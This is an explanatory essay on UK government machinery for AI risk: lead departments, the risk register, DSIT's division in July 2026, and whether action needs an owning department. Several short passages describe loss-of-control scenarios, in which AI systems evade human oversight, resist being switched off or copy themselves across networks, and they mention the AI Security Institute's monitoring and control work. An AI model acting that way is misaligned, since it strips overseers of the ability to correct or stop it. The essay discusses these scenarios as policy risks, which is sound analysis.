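# Which UK department should be responsible for AI risk, and whether action has to wait for one

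## How the UK makes a department responsible for a risk

The British government does most of its work through departments, each headed by a minister who answers to Parliament for a group of subjects, such as health, transport or defence. New technologies do not always fit these groups. When scientists or engineers outside government warn of a danger that no minister has handled before, it may fall under two departments or none, leaving nobody in government clearly responsible for it. This has happened with artificial intelligence (AI). Responsibility for AI has changed hands more than once, most recently in July 2026, when the government abolished its technology department and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments and supports the prime minister. Such warnings have led to disputes about which department should be responsible for AI risk and whether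 ministers can act before any department is.

Both disputes depend on what "responsible" means, and in British practice it means several things at once.

### Ministers, money and the prime minister

The oldest meaning of responsibility is constitutional. Ministers take the decisions and account to Parliament for the policies, decisions and actions of their departments and agencies, according to *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's handbook for managing crises. Civil servants answer to ministers and may exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf, under a legal rule called the Carltona principle, but the minister remains responsible. A member of Parliament who wants to know what the government is doing about flooding can therefore ask a particular secretary of state, but has no obvious minister to ask about a danger that belongs to no department.

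A department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, normally reports to the minister. But as the department's principal accounting officer, he or she also reports to Parliament, directly and personally, on how the department uses its resources and whether its spending is proper and within the rules. Any money for studying a new danger therefore has to come from some department's budget, and that department's permanent secretary has to be ready to justify it. This gives a department a reason to hesitate over a subject that is not clearly its own, though a determined minister can overcome that hesitation.

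The prime minister sits above both and is responsible for the overall organisation of the executive and for allocating functions between ministers. When a prime minister creates, merges or abolishes departments, or moves work from one to another, Whitehall calls it a machinery of government change. This power matters for new risks because departments may each insist that a subject belongs to another, and the prime minister can resolve this by giving it to one of them.

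### The lead government department

The government has a second, more explicit system for emergencies. The Cabinet Office decides in advance which department will take charge of each type of emergency, and that department becomes the "lead government department".

In July 2002 Lord Macdonald of Tradeston, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords it was essential to be clear in advance which department would lead whenever central government had to step in (Hansard, 2002). He announced a new list of lead departments, which officials had revised partly because the prime minister had reorganised departments since the last election. The UK government's *The Role of Lead Government Departments in Planning for and Managing Crises*, an undated Cabinet Office paper from about the same time, is probably the one he placed in the parliamentary libraries with the list. It required a lead department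 to plan, train and run exercises, watch for changing threats in its field, account to Parliament and give evidence to any later public inquiry. The lead department also had to negotiate with the Treasury for any extra money it needed, so if a danger had no lead department, nobody was responsible for asking for funds to deal with it.

*The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK government, 2023) divides a lead department's work into six duties. Anticipation means scanning for new and changing risks and choosing which ones to prepare for. Assessment means working out how likely each risk is and how bad it could get. Prevention and mitigation means acting to stop the event from happening or to make it less severe. Preparation means writing plans and testing them in exercises. Response covers the decisions that deal with the immediate effects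 of an emergency, and recovery covers what follows, which can include years of rebuilding. Only response and recovery require an emergency, so a department that follows this system should be carrying out the other four duties all the time.

The Cabinet Office usually gives the lead to the department that already has primary policy responsibility for the risk and expertise in the area that the emergency would affect. This is sensible enough where a policy exists, but it helps less with a danger on which no department has a policy yet. The lead department has to identify the other departments whose help it needs, make sure that each knows its role, and coordinate them.

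Financial services is the simplest entry on the official list. The Treasury makes policy on financial services, so it leads on identifying and assessing the risk that they break down, on preventing and preparing for a breakdown, on the response and on recovery. (The Treasury does not supervise individual banks. Separate regulators do that.)

In England, the environment department, Defra, assesses the risk of flooding, prepares for it and leads the response to a flood. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, which was called the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities when the government updated the list in August 2023, then leads recovery. Responsibility passes from one department to the other because the effects of an emergency change as it goes on, and different effects call for different skills. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own arrangements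 for floods, as they do for other devolved matters.

The table sets these two entries beside three less tidy ones, all from the August 2023 list.

| Emergency | Identifies and assesses the risk | Prevents, prepares and responds | Leads recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of financial services | Treasury | Treasury | Treasury |
| Flooding (England) | Defra | Defra | Housing and communities department |
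| Volcanic eruption that disrupts air traffic | Met Office identifies; transport department assesses | Transport department | Transport department |
| Severe space weather (Great Britain) | Met Office | Technology department for space services; transport department for aviation; energy department for electricity | The same three departments |
| Release of a dangerous pathogen from a workplace (England) | Health department, with the Health and Safety Executive on regulatory matters | Health and Safety Executive on prevention; health department on response | Health department |

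No single department is in charge of the response to severe space weather, disturbances from the sun that can damage satellites and power grids. Each department deals with the effects on its own sector. A large part of the list follows the same principle. For telecommunications, energy, water, food, transport and finance, the Cabinet Office assigns the lead according to what has stopped working. The cause, which might be a cyber attack, a software failure, sabotage or a broken supply chain, doesn't affect the choice. For example, the Treasury leads if faulty software halts payments, and the transport department leads if it halts trains. A new technology can therefore have several lead departments for the damage it might do but no lead department for the technology itself.

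Uncertainty about which department should lead is not supposed to delay the response to an emergency. The Amber Book gives the example of a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder, which would start in the energy department's field and move into the Home Office's. In such cases, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response, and leads it if necessary, while it advises the Prime Minister's Office on which department should take over. The prime minister decides, and the Cabinet Office hands the work to that department. The paper from about 2002 contained much the same rule, with the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, as the temporary lead.

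Warnings are harder to assign to a department than disasters already under way. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency includes an event or situation that may cause serious damage, so in principle the fallback could apply before any harm occurs. But the slow-building emergencies that the UK government describes in the Amber Book, such as an outbreak of disease abroad, a supplier close to insolvency, or a storm forecast for seven days' time, give days, weeks or months of notice. A researcher's warning about a technology ten years away is different, and the duty of anticipation does not clearly cover it either, because each department scans within the areas assigned to it. A danger at the edge of every department's field can therefore fall under neither rule. It ought to appear in the national risk assessment.

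### The risk assessment and the register

The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's classified judgement of the most serious risks to the country over the next two to five years. The Cabinet Office produces it, and all departments agree it collectively. Officials identify candidate risks by consulting people across government, scientists, independent experts and practitioners, and each risk then has a lead department as its owner, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The owner estimates the risk's likelihood and impact by a set method, and panels of outside specialists, each with an independent chair, challenge these estimates.

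For every risk, the owner writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding very unlikely extremes. Planners work from that scenario instead of trying to list everything that could go wrong. The government wants a range of scenarios wide enough to cover the common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, so that the same preparations serve for several causes. An expert who points out that a danger is missing from the assessment may therefore be told that the country has already prepared for its effects under a different risk. How good that answer is depends on whether the new danger would behave like the ones already assessed.

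The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of its risk assessment, on 14 July 2026. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Each of the 95 gets two scores from one to five, one for impact and one for likelihood. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy, security and the environment. Likelihood runs from below 0.2% to above 25%, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic from a pathogen not yet known scores five for impact and four for likelihood, which means a chance of 5% to 25%.

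This method suits events such as floods, fires and terrorist attacks. It is less suited to conditions that worsen over years, and the UK government moved those into a separate exercise. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, groups 26 long-term risks into seven themes. The risks include climate change, antimicrobial resistance, dependence on global supply chains and the effects of AI. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose them after consulting officials and outside experts. They used scenarios and maps of how one risk makes another worse instead of scoring each risk, because they judged that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic and enduring risks.

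The government also does not assign a lead department to a chronic risk, and this is the difference that matters for ownership. The Amber Book attributes this to the "cross-cutting nature" of chronic risks, which call for a whole-of-government effort, and asks policy teams to build mitigation into their own work "where appropriate". This instruction is weak compared with the six duties of a lead department. The analysis itself gives examples of mitigation, with the caveat that they may not represent current policy.

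Departments may still work on a risk that has no lead. Animal diseases are on the chronic list, for example, and Defra has an entire apparatus for them and leads on outbreaks. Only some chronic risks have a strong policy department behind them, and the classification does not show which. The UK government has also linked the two systems. Whenever it updates the register, the owners of acute risks must now show how chronic risks contribute to theirs. A department that owns the risk of cyber attacks therefore has to examine how AI affects them, but someone else would have to consider AI's other effects.

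### Three tiers of crisis response

The Amber Book sets out three levels of response to an emergency. The government updated it in April 2025, for the first time in more than a decade.

The emergency services, councils and NHS bodies handle most emergencies locally, and central departments do no more than monitor them. When the effects spread across sectors or exceed what local bodies can manage, the lead government department steps in. It gathers information, makes a plan, coordinates other departments, speaks to the public and accounts to Parliament. In the most serious cases, ministers meet in COBR (the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms) to make decisions together, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the whole response. An emergency may move up through these levels or start at the top, as a terrorist attack would.

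When COBR meets, the lead department continues to deal with the cause and main effects of the emergency, and its secretary of state is accountable to Parliament for the collective response. The handbook also makes the "lead minister" for the COBR response accountable to Parliament for the collective response. Often the two will be the same politician. When they are not, because the prime minister has taken the lead or given it to a colleague, the handbook does not make clear how the two ministers divide that responsibility. It is clearer about officials. Each COBR response has one senior official in charge of coordination, and if it is unclear who that should be, the Cabinet Secretary, who in most governments is also head of the civil service, does the job until he or she has appointed someone.

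The Cabinet Office, rather than the department that owns the risk, leads the response to emergencies that could disrupt the whole of national life, but the two share the planning beforehand. The Covid-19 Inquiry had called for an end to the lead department model in emergencies of that size, as Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. As a compromise, the UK government kept the model but gave the Cabinet Office a role alongside the lead department. The government had intended to publish new guidance by the end of 2025 on exactly what it expects of a lead department, but in July 2026 the Cabinet Office gave autumn 2026 as the date.

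### Five things that "owning" a risk can mean

Responsibility for a risk involves at least five jobs: answering for the risk in Parliament, making policy on it, maintaining the risk assessment, running the crisis response, and regulating whoever creates the danger. One department may do all of them, but often several departments and agencies divide them.

Answering in Parliament is the easiest responsibility to arrange, because the prime minister only has to say which minister will do it. This ensures that questions reach a minister, but not that the minister has staff, money or a view on the risk. A minister can answer questions about a danger correctly for years without reducing it.

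Making policy means deciding whether the government should pay for research, propose a law, negotiate with other countries or leave the matter alone. When the Cabinet Office designates a lead for a risk, it normally looks for the department that makes policy on that risk. An outside expert with a proposal, and not only a warning, also has to go to that department.

Keeping the risk assessment is a narrower responsibility. The body that does it monitors the danger, writes the scenario and estimates how likely and how bad it is, but may have no power over the outcome. The Met Office identifies and assesses severe space weather, but under the 2023 list the departments for energy, transport and technology had to prepare the grid, the airlines and the satellites for it. The assessment can still matter a great deal for a new danger, because a risk on the national assessment gets an owner and a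 place in emergency planning.

Running the crisis response takes different abilities, such as speed, communications and authority over other departments. The Cabinet Office can run the response to an emergency even if it has never made policy on the subject. A department may know a subject thoroughly but lack the reach across government to lead a national response, which is why COBR exists.

Regulating means setting or enforcing rules for the firms, laboratories or people whose activity creates the danger. Unlike the other four jobs, it generally needs powers that Parliament has given in law, so a prime minister cannot create a regulator merely by reorganising civil servants. The regulator and the department that leads the emergency response can be in different parts of government. The Health and Safety Executive, which comes under the Department for Work and Pensions, enforces the safety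 rules meant to stop pathogens escaping from laboratories, but if one escapes in England, the health department leads the response. For food contamination in England, the Food Standards Agency is both a regulator and the lead. The UK government says that owning a risk does not interfere with a regulator's independence. However, the Amber Book requires the Cabinet Office to find another department to lead if a body's regulatory duties stop it from doing everything a lead department must do in an emergency.

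## Who has been responsible for AI in the UK since 2018

The UK government first gave AI its own staff in 2018, when it set up the Office for Artificial Intelligence as a joint unit of two departments. BEIS, the business department, was then responsible for science, research funding and industrial policy, and DCMS, the culture department, was responsible for data, telecoms and the internet. AI fell partly under each, so the unit's officials worked for ministers in both.

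The Office for AI wrote strategy and coordinated other departments. It oversaw the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement with industry on research, skills and investment, and led on the National AI Strategy of September 2021. It could draft a policy on dangerous systems and press other departments to adopt it. But it couldn't inspect a company or give it orders, and it needed a minister to take up any proposal for a law.

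DCMS also set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018. This advisory body, whose board came from outside government, studied subjects such as bias in algorithms and online targeting. Ministers could ignore its recommendations. The government had intended to put the centre on a statutory footing, which would have made it more independent, but never did. The centre was part of a new department by 2024, when the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

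### One department for technology, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, broke up BEIS and created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT took over science and innovation from BEIS and digital policy from DCMS, along with both AI bodies. For the first time, one secretary of state was responsible for AI policy and could bid for money, propose bills and negotiate with other governments on it.

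DSIT also promoted the AI industry. It set up AI Growth Zones, where data centre developers get tailored approval procedures and power access, and oversaw the creation of a state-backed fund that invests in British AI companies, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

In autumn 2023 DSIT established a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate work on reducing the likelihood and impact of AI risks. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, those risks include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control of it. The function works with the AI Security Institute, which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025.

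The institute tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Its control team designs procedures to stop a system from undermining human oversight, such as having people audit any action that an automatic monitor flags. A separate alignment team funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. However, the institute cannot require a company to submit a model. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body and would consult on legislation, but it had not published any when the library wrote its briefing.

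The institute's access to models therefore depends on the companies and, in practice, on the US government too. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. In a letter that month, the institute cited Anthropic's statement that only American organisations could use its Mythos 5.1 model. The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us* that by 12 October, after weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, the institute was again evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

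DSIT had little direct power over developers. A 2023 white paper set out principles for existing regulators to apply to uses of AI in their fields, and Parliament passed no law specific to AI. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than a single large bill. DSIT could have brought a bill to Parliament at any time, so the lack of a responsible department cannot explain why it had not.

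Meanwhile, DSIT grew. In July 2024 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, moved three Cabinet Office bodies into it: the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for public services, the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Government Digital Service. He wanted DSIT to be the "digital centre of government", according to his written statement, republished on Parallel Parliament. In June 2025 he also moved responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as he announced in *Machinery of Government* (Starmer, 2025). DSIT was then responsible both for defending government computers and for testing whether AI models could attack such systems.

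### The division of DSIT in July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet first published on 22 July, sets out where DSIT's main functions went. The table also includes two functions that left the Cabinet Office at the same time.

| Function | Department before July 2026 | Department since July 2026 | Minister in charge of the department |
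|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | BIST | Jonathan Reynolds |
| Screening of investments for national security | Cabinet Office | BIST | Jonathan Reynolds |
| Government Digital Service | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy |
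| Telecoms | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy |
| Online safety and disinformation | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy |
| Policy on digital identity | Cabinet Office | DCMS | Lisa Nandy |

The business and trade department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) after it absorbed DSIT's work on science. It also gained investment screening, which matters for AI because a buyer must notify the government before taking over certain companies in sensitive sectors, including AI.

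The Cabinet Office has the largest share of AI policy, but the fact sheet does not cover everything DSIT did on AI. For example, it has no entry for the Central AI Risk Function or for policy on regulating AI developers. Both would fit under "AI strategy", so officials may have moved them for that reason.

It is also hard to say which department is responsible for government cyber security. Starmer had put it into the Government Digital Service, which went to DCMS. But in October 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, who has a post in the Cabinet Office, was to lead the cross-government programme on defending against cyber attacks (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*).

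The prime minister also created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Lord Vallance, a former DSIT minister, chairs it. The taskforce is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that houses No. 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, and is supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Jade Leung was the adviser until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the taskforce, and the government promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

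### The AI minister's two departments

Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI and online safety in September 2025, as a parliamentary under secretary of state, the lowest rank of minister. He worked for one secretary of state, Kendall, in one department. In July 2026 Burnham made him the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet and gave him a joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST.

Narayan attends Cabinet, so he can take part when senior ministers discuss AI, but he does not run a department. The ministers above him are Haigh in the Cabinet Office and Reynolds, the secretary of state, in BIST. Haigh is chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, an old title that the head of the Cabinet Office often holds, and first secretary of state, which marks her as one of the prime minister's closest deputies. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*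 describes her other large job, running No. 10 North, the new Manchester office for economic growth outside London.

The minister in charge of a department usually answers to Parliament for it, so Haigh is accountable for the AI Security Institute and Reynolds for research and innovation. Narayan can speak for the government on both. But if the Cabinet Office wanted to restrict a technology that BIST wanted to promote, he would have a superior on each side, and the prime minister or Cabinet would have to settle the disagreement. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found the exact division of responsibilities between the ministers unclear.

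The online safety half of Narayan's old job has gone to DCMS, where Nandy is secretary of state. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said he was working closely with her on new social harms. An MP worried about AI-generated abuse images would therefore probably go to Nandy first, and one worried about a model that resists being switched off would go to Haigh or Narayan.

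### Where AI stands in the risk system

While responsibility for AI policy moved between departments, the government continued to class AI as a chronic risk, the category that has no lead department. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 includes AI. The National Risk Register refers to AI but has no separate entries for chronic risks. The Cabinet Office explained in an earlier edition that it left them out to keep the register usable for emergency planners.

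In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios for loss of control. Jarvis replied, without saying yes or no, that officials kept all the register's risks under review and that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which covered risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed and Jarvis, 2026), the record of this exchange, is good evidence that officials had written such scenarios down, but it does not show how likely they thought the scenarios were or what they planned to do.

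The government revised the National Risk Register on 14 July 2026, six days before Burnham took office. It added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" that draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

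However, none of the additions the government described was for loss of control, and AI itself remained a chronic risk. In its guide to the new edition, the government treats AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. This makes sense when a criminal uses AI in an attack, since planners are already familiar with the target and the damage. It fits loss of control less well, because there may be no attacker to deter or arrest, and responders might have to find and shut down the system itself.

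The list of lead government departments has no entry for AI either. The August 2023 version covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to disruption of the armed forces. The UK government made its categories broader than the risk register's because departments also have to look out for new risks, so the register's treatment of AI does not fully explain the omission. AI is missing partly because the list came out before the AI Safety Institute and the Central AI Risk Function existed. The government also withheld a small number of risk types for national security reasons, and one of those might concern AI.

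The government had not updated the list by June 2026, and the list went out of date a month later when DSIT was abolished. DSIT has duties under four of the 46 entries, all concerning telecoms or services that rely on satellites. DCMS is now responsible for telecoms, but the July fact sheet does not mention space. The refreshed expectations for lead departments, due in autumn 2026, concern how a lead should do its job. The Cabinet Office did not mention a new list when it announced them.

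It is also unclear who now keeps DSIT's AI risk register, because the July fact sheet does not assign it to any department. The Cabinet Office is the most likely, since it took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute and already runs the national risk assessment. If it does have the register, the same department now produces both the AI register and the national one, which would make it easier to move a loss-of-control scenario from one to the other.

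Departments may also have lacked a common definition of loss of control. In a July 2025 report for the government, the US research organisation RAND recommended that governments and developers agree a clear, shared definition of the term and criteria for detecting loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked DSIT how it defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's answer of 5 March, also headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the AI Security Institute's research and a funding scheme of up to £27 million for alignment projects, but did not define the term or address whether departments shared a definition. By October the Cabinet Office was publicly describing loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This is a start, but it is too loose for an official to use to determine when an incident has begun.

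### Who does each of the five jobs for AI

Owning a risk involves five jobs, and the table shows who did each of them for AI in mid-October 2026.

| Job | Who does it for AI | What has no published holder |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in Parliament | Haigh and Narayan for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute; Reynolds for science and innovation; Nandy for online safety | None of the main subjects, though several ministers divide them |
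| Making policy | Cabinet Office for overall strategy; BIST and DCMS in their own fields | Policy on regulating AI developers, which the July fact sheet does not assign |
| Keeping the risk assessment | Cabinet Office, with the Government Office for Science, for AI as a chronic risk | The former DSIT risk register; a lead department for AI as a risk |
| Running the crisis response | The department for whichever sector stops working; the Cabinet Office if the lead is unclear | A designated lead for an emergency caused by AI |
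| Regulating | Existing regulators, each in its own field | A regulator for the developers of advanced AI models |

The first two jobs are better handled now than they were in 2018. An outside expert with a proposal on AI risk now has an obvious minister to write to, and that minister attends Cabinet. Narayan has also said the government will legislate wherever necessary. This suggests that the Cabinet Office would have a large part in any AI bill, though the fact sheet does not say so.

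Responsibility for responding to an AI crisis is less settled. If an AI system disrupted only hospitals, the health department would lead. If a system copied itself across networks and interfered with several sectors at once, no department would be the obvious lead, so the Cabinet Office would coordinate the response until the prime minister chose one.

Under this fallback, someone would take charge during an emergency of this kind, but nobody has a duty to write and rehearse a plan for one beforehand. Officials have begun some of that work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced that the government was working with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warned that a major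 incident of this kind could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments are set up to handle. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which the foreign secretary is responsible for, so the work already involves a minister outside the three departments that divided DSIT's functions. The announcement did not name a lead department.

Regulation is the job with the clearest gap, and only Parliament can fill it. The government was considering stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The options included protecting hospitals and utilities from loss of control and finding ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research organisation, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable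 or obligation on AI developers, as ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said that even a duty to report incidents might fall only on essential service operators, who would be the victims, and not on the companies that built the AI.

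## The case that nothing happens until a department is responsible

Some people who study how the UK government prepares for disasters believe that a risk no one in government is responsible for gets little attention until it does harm. On this view, what happens to an expert's warning about AI depends largely on gaps in responsibility, such as the lack of a designated lead for an AI emergency. The government's official position is similar. Its Resilience Framework of December 2022 called clear ownership essential to anticipating, preparing for and responding to risks, and the government repeated the point when it updated its list of lead departments in August 2023.

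The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) contains much of the evidence for this view and some of the evidence against it. A committee set up during the Covid-19 pandemic wrote it after hearing 85 witnesses, including former ministers and government scientists.

### The steps from a warning to a law

If a researcher had written to the government in 2021 to propose a law making developers test whether their AI systems might escape their operators' control, the proposal would still have been far from becoming law.

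Before a letter about AI risk could lead to action, an official would have to read it as part of their job. Officials who work on other subjects may find it interesting, but they can do little except forward it. *Three lines of defence*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's written evidence to the Lords committee, proposed an AI Risk Unit in BEIS with three officials assigned to the subject. One would run the unit, one would coordinate with a new central office for risk, and one would deal with the rest of the department. The unit might track progress in AI research and bring technical specialists into government.

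The work then needs money, and if no department is responsible for the danger, nobody bids for it. Ord costed his unit at about £260,000 a year, including pensions and office space, which is very little for a government department. But Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Lords committee that departments spend on what is happening now and tend not to invest seriously in what might never happen. Treasury rules reinforce this habit by having officials discount future benefits when they compare costs and benefits. At 3.5% a year, the standard rate at the time, £100 of damage avoided in thirty years counts as about £36 today.

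Next, if the policy affects several departments, the minister in charge usually has to write to a Cabinet committee for its agreement before the government adopts it. Members can object or demand changes, so the minister has to care enough to argue. The political reward for doing so is small. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, pointed out to the Lords committee that any one major disaster is unlikely to happen during a particular government's term. If no minister is responsible for the danger, nobody has a duty to write to the Cabinet committee, and a minister who volunteered might be intruding on a colleague's subject.

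A law also needs a place in the legislative programme. Parliament has time for only some of the bills departments want, so they bid for places and senior ministers choose among the bids. The successful department supplies the officials who work out the details, instructs the lawyers who draft the bill, and provides a minister to take it through both Houses. A backbench MP or a peer can introduce a bill on almost anything, but few such bills become law without the government's help.

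Finally, Parliament needs someone to question. Ministers and officials prepare for the questions they expect, so this affects the earlier steps too. Most Commons select committees examine a single department, so a danger that no department is responsible for may have no committee either. Charlotte Pickles, then director of the think tank Reform, doubted that committees organised by department would stop departments from planning separately.

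If no department is responsible for a risk, a warning about it probably goes little further than the person who reads it. An interested official can read a paper on any subject and invite its author to a meeting, but cannot spend public money on the subject or seek the Cabinet's agreement in a minister's name. The claim that nothing happens without a department is much stronger for legislation than for research, however, because a research grant requires an official and a budget but no bill.

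### What the advocates of ownership asked for

In 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee followed up an earlier inquiry into AI. Because responsibility for AI was then divided, the House of Lords questioned two ministers together, Amanda Solloway from BEIS and Caroline Dinenage from DCMS. The committee concluded that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better, according to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the original inquiry, said that coordination "must start at the top" (*Government can’t be complacent with AI, says Lords report*). The committee also wanted a chief data officer appointed, which UKAuthority's *Lords call for increased effort on ethical AI* described as a crucial step.

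The committee's main concerns were the ethics of AI and the public sector's use of data, rather than catastrophe. Coordination from the top also differs from making a single department responsible, because it leaves the subject divided and relies on senior ministers to settle disputes. The government replied within about two months, in *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021). The Lords did not debate the report until 25 May 2022, seventeen months after its publication (Hansard, 2022). Parliament was therefore slow to press the government even on a subject for which two ministers already answered.

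Ord's proposal dealt directly with catastrophic risk. He borrowed a method from industry called "three lines of defence", in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a central team supervises them, and an independent body audits the results. In his version, eight Risk Ownership Units inside departments and public bodies would manage risks day to day. A new deputy national security adviser would be the "single point of accountability" for all of them, and an institute outside government would do the audits. The scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, about half to run the three lines and half for the first changes.

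However, Ord wanted to divide responsibility for AI risk among several bodies. Besides the unit in BEIS, he wanted one in the Ministry of Defence to deal with autonomous weapons and keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Another, in the research funder UKRI, would commission work on AI safety. Each part of the problem would have a named owner, and one senior official would be accountable for how all the parts were managed.

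Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) made much the same proposal in *Future Proof*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. Their scheme would be led by a Chief Risk Officer and cost an estimated £8.3 million a year. They judged that the government was paying some attention to AI risk, but not much. They wanted the government to make one body responsible for preparing for the full range of biological threats, but for AI they listed particular measures instead, such as better tracking of research progress, at £600,000 a year. Jade Leung, who worked with them on the report, later became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

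In December 2021, the Lords committee on risk planning supported clearer ownership of risks but doubted that this would be enough. It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside the departments and under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to set standards and audit each department's plans. It also wanted ministers to restore the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats and hazards, which the government had suspended in July 2019. Lord Ricketts had told the committee that ministers must "own" the priorities they set among risks.

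Some witnesses went further and asked for a minister for resilience or a dedicated emergency planning agency. The committee was not persuaded that either would overcome the reluctance to spend on unlikely disasters. It quoted Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, who said a new ministry would be "starved of funds in just the same way for just the same reasons". He thought no minister for resilience would ever be senior enough to make the chancellor and prime minister pay for something that was not happening.

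The committee also found a problem with the lead department system. Its witnesses thought the principle was sound, but in practice departments failed to plan for risks assigned to another department. The Cabinet Office could encourage them to cooperate but could not compel them. Making one department responsible for a risk can therefore give the others a reason not to plan for it.

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK government agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report. The Resilience Framework, published nine months later, created a resilience subcommittee of the National Security Council, much as the peers had asked, and a Head of Resilience. But the new head worked inside the Cabinet Office, while the peers had wanted their risk officer to lead a body outside the departments. The Framework also promised clear ownership of all risks,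 including complex and catastrophic ones. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience said this would be a major improvement "if done thoroughly", with advice from outside experts.

In 2023, the UK Government claimed that its updated list of lead departments ensured that "all known risks" remained fully owned and managed, but the list left out AI. Perhaps the government thought that being responsible for AI policy counted as owning the risk.

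### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who say that nothing happens until a department is responsible may mean any of three things, and each would take different evidence to refute.

The strongest version of this claim is that the government never acts on a warning unless a department is responsible for the danger. A single clear exception would refute it, such as ministers paying for a programme or passing a law against a danger before anyone had made a department responsible for it.

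A second claim is that making a department responsible for a danger is enough to ensure action. Few advocates say this outright, but anyone who treats the choice of department as the whole solution is assuming it. A case in which a responsible department neglected a credible warning, despite having the time and means to act, would refute the claim. A department that studied the warning and found good reasons to do nothing would not be a fair counterexample. Letwin argues against this claim, and the Lords committee largely accepted his argument.

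The most modest claim is that a responsible department makes action more likely and faster. A single exception does not refute it, just as one lifelong smoker living to ninety does not show that smoking is safe. Refuting it would require comparing many similarly serious warnings and finding that those with a responsible department led to action no more often, and no sooner, than those without.

All three claims depend on what counts as responsibility and what counts as action. The fairest test of responsibility is whether, when the warning arrived, a department already made policy on the danger and its minister answered to Parliament for it. Without that date, a defender of the first claim could say that whichever department eventually acted had been responsible all along. Where two departments shared a subject, as BEIS and DCMS shared AI until February 2023, the test is whether either had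 accepted the particular danger as its job. Action means committing money, staff or legal powers to reducing the danger, so a speech does not count.

With those definitions, any past warning fits into one of four boxes.

| | The government acted | The government did not act |
|---|---|---|
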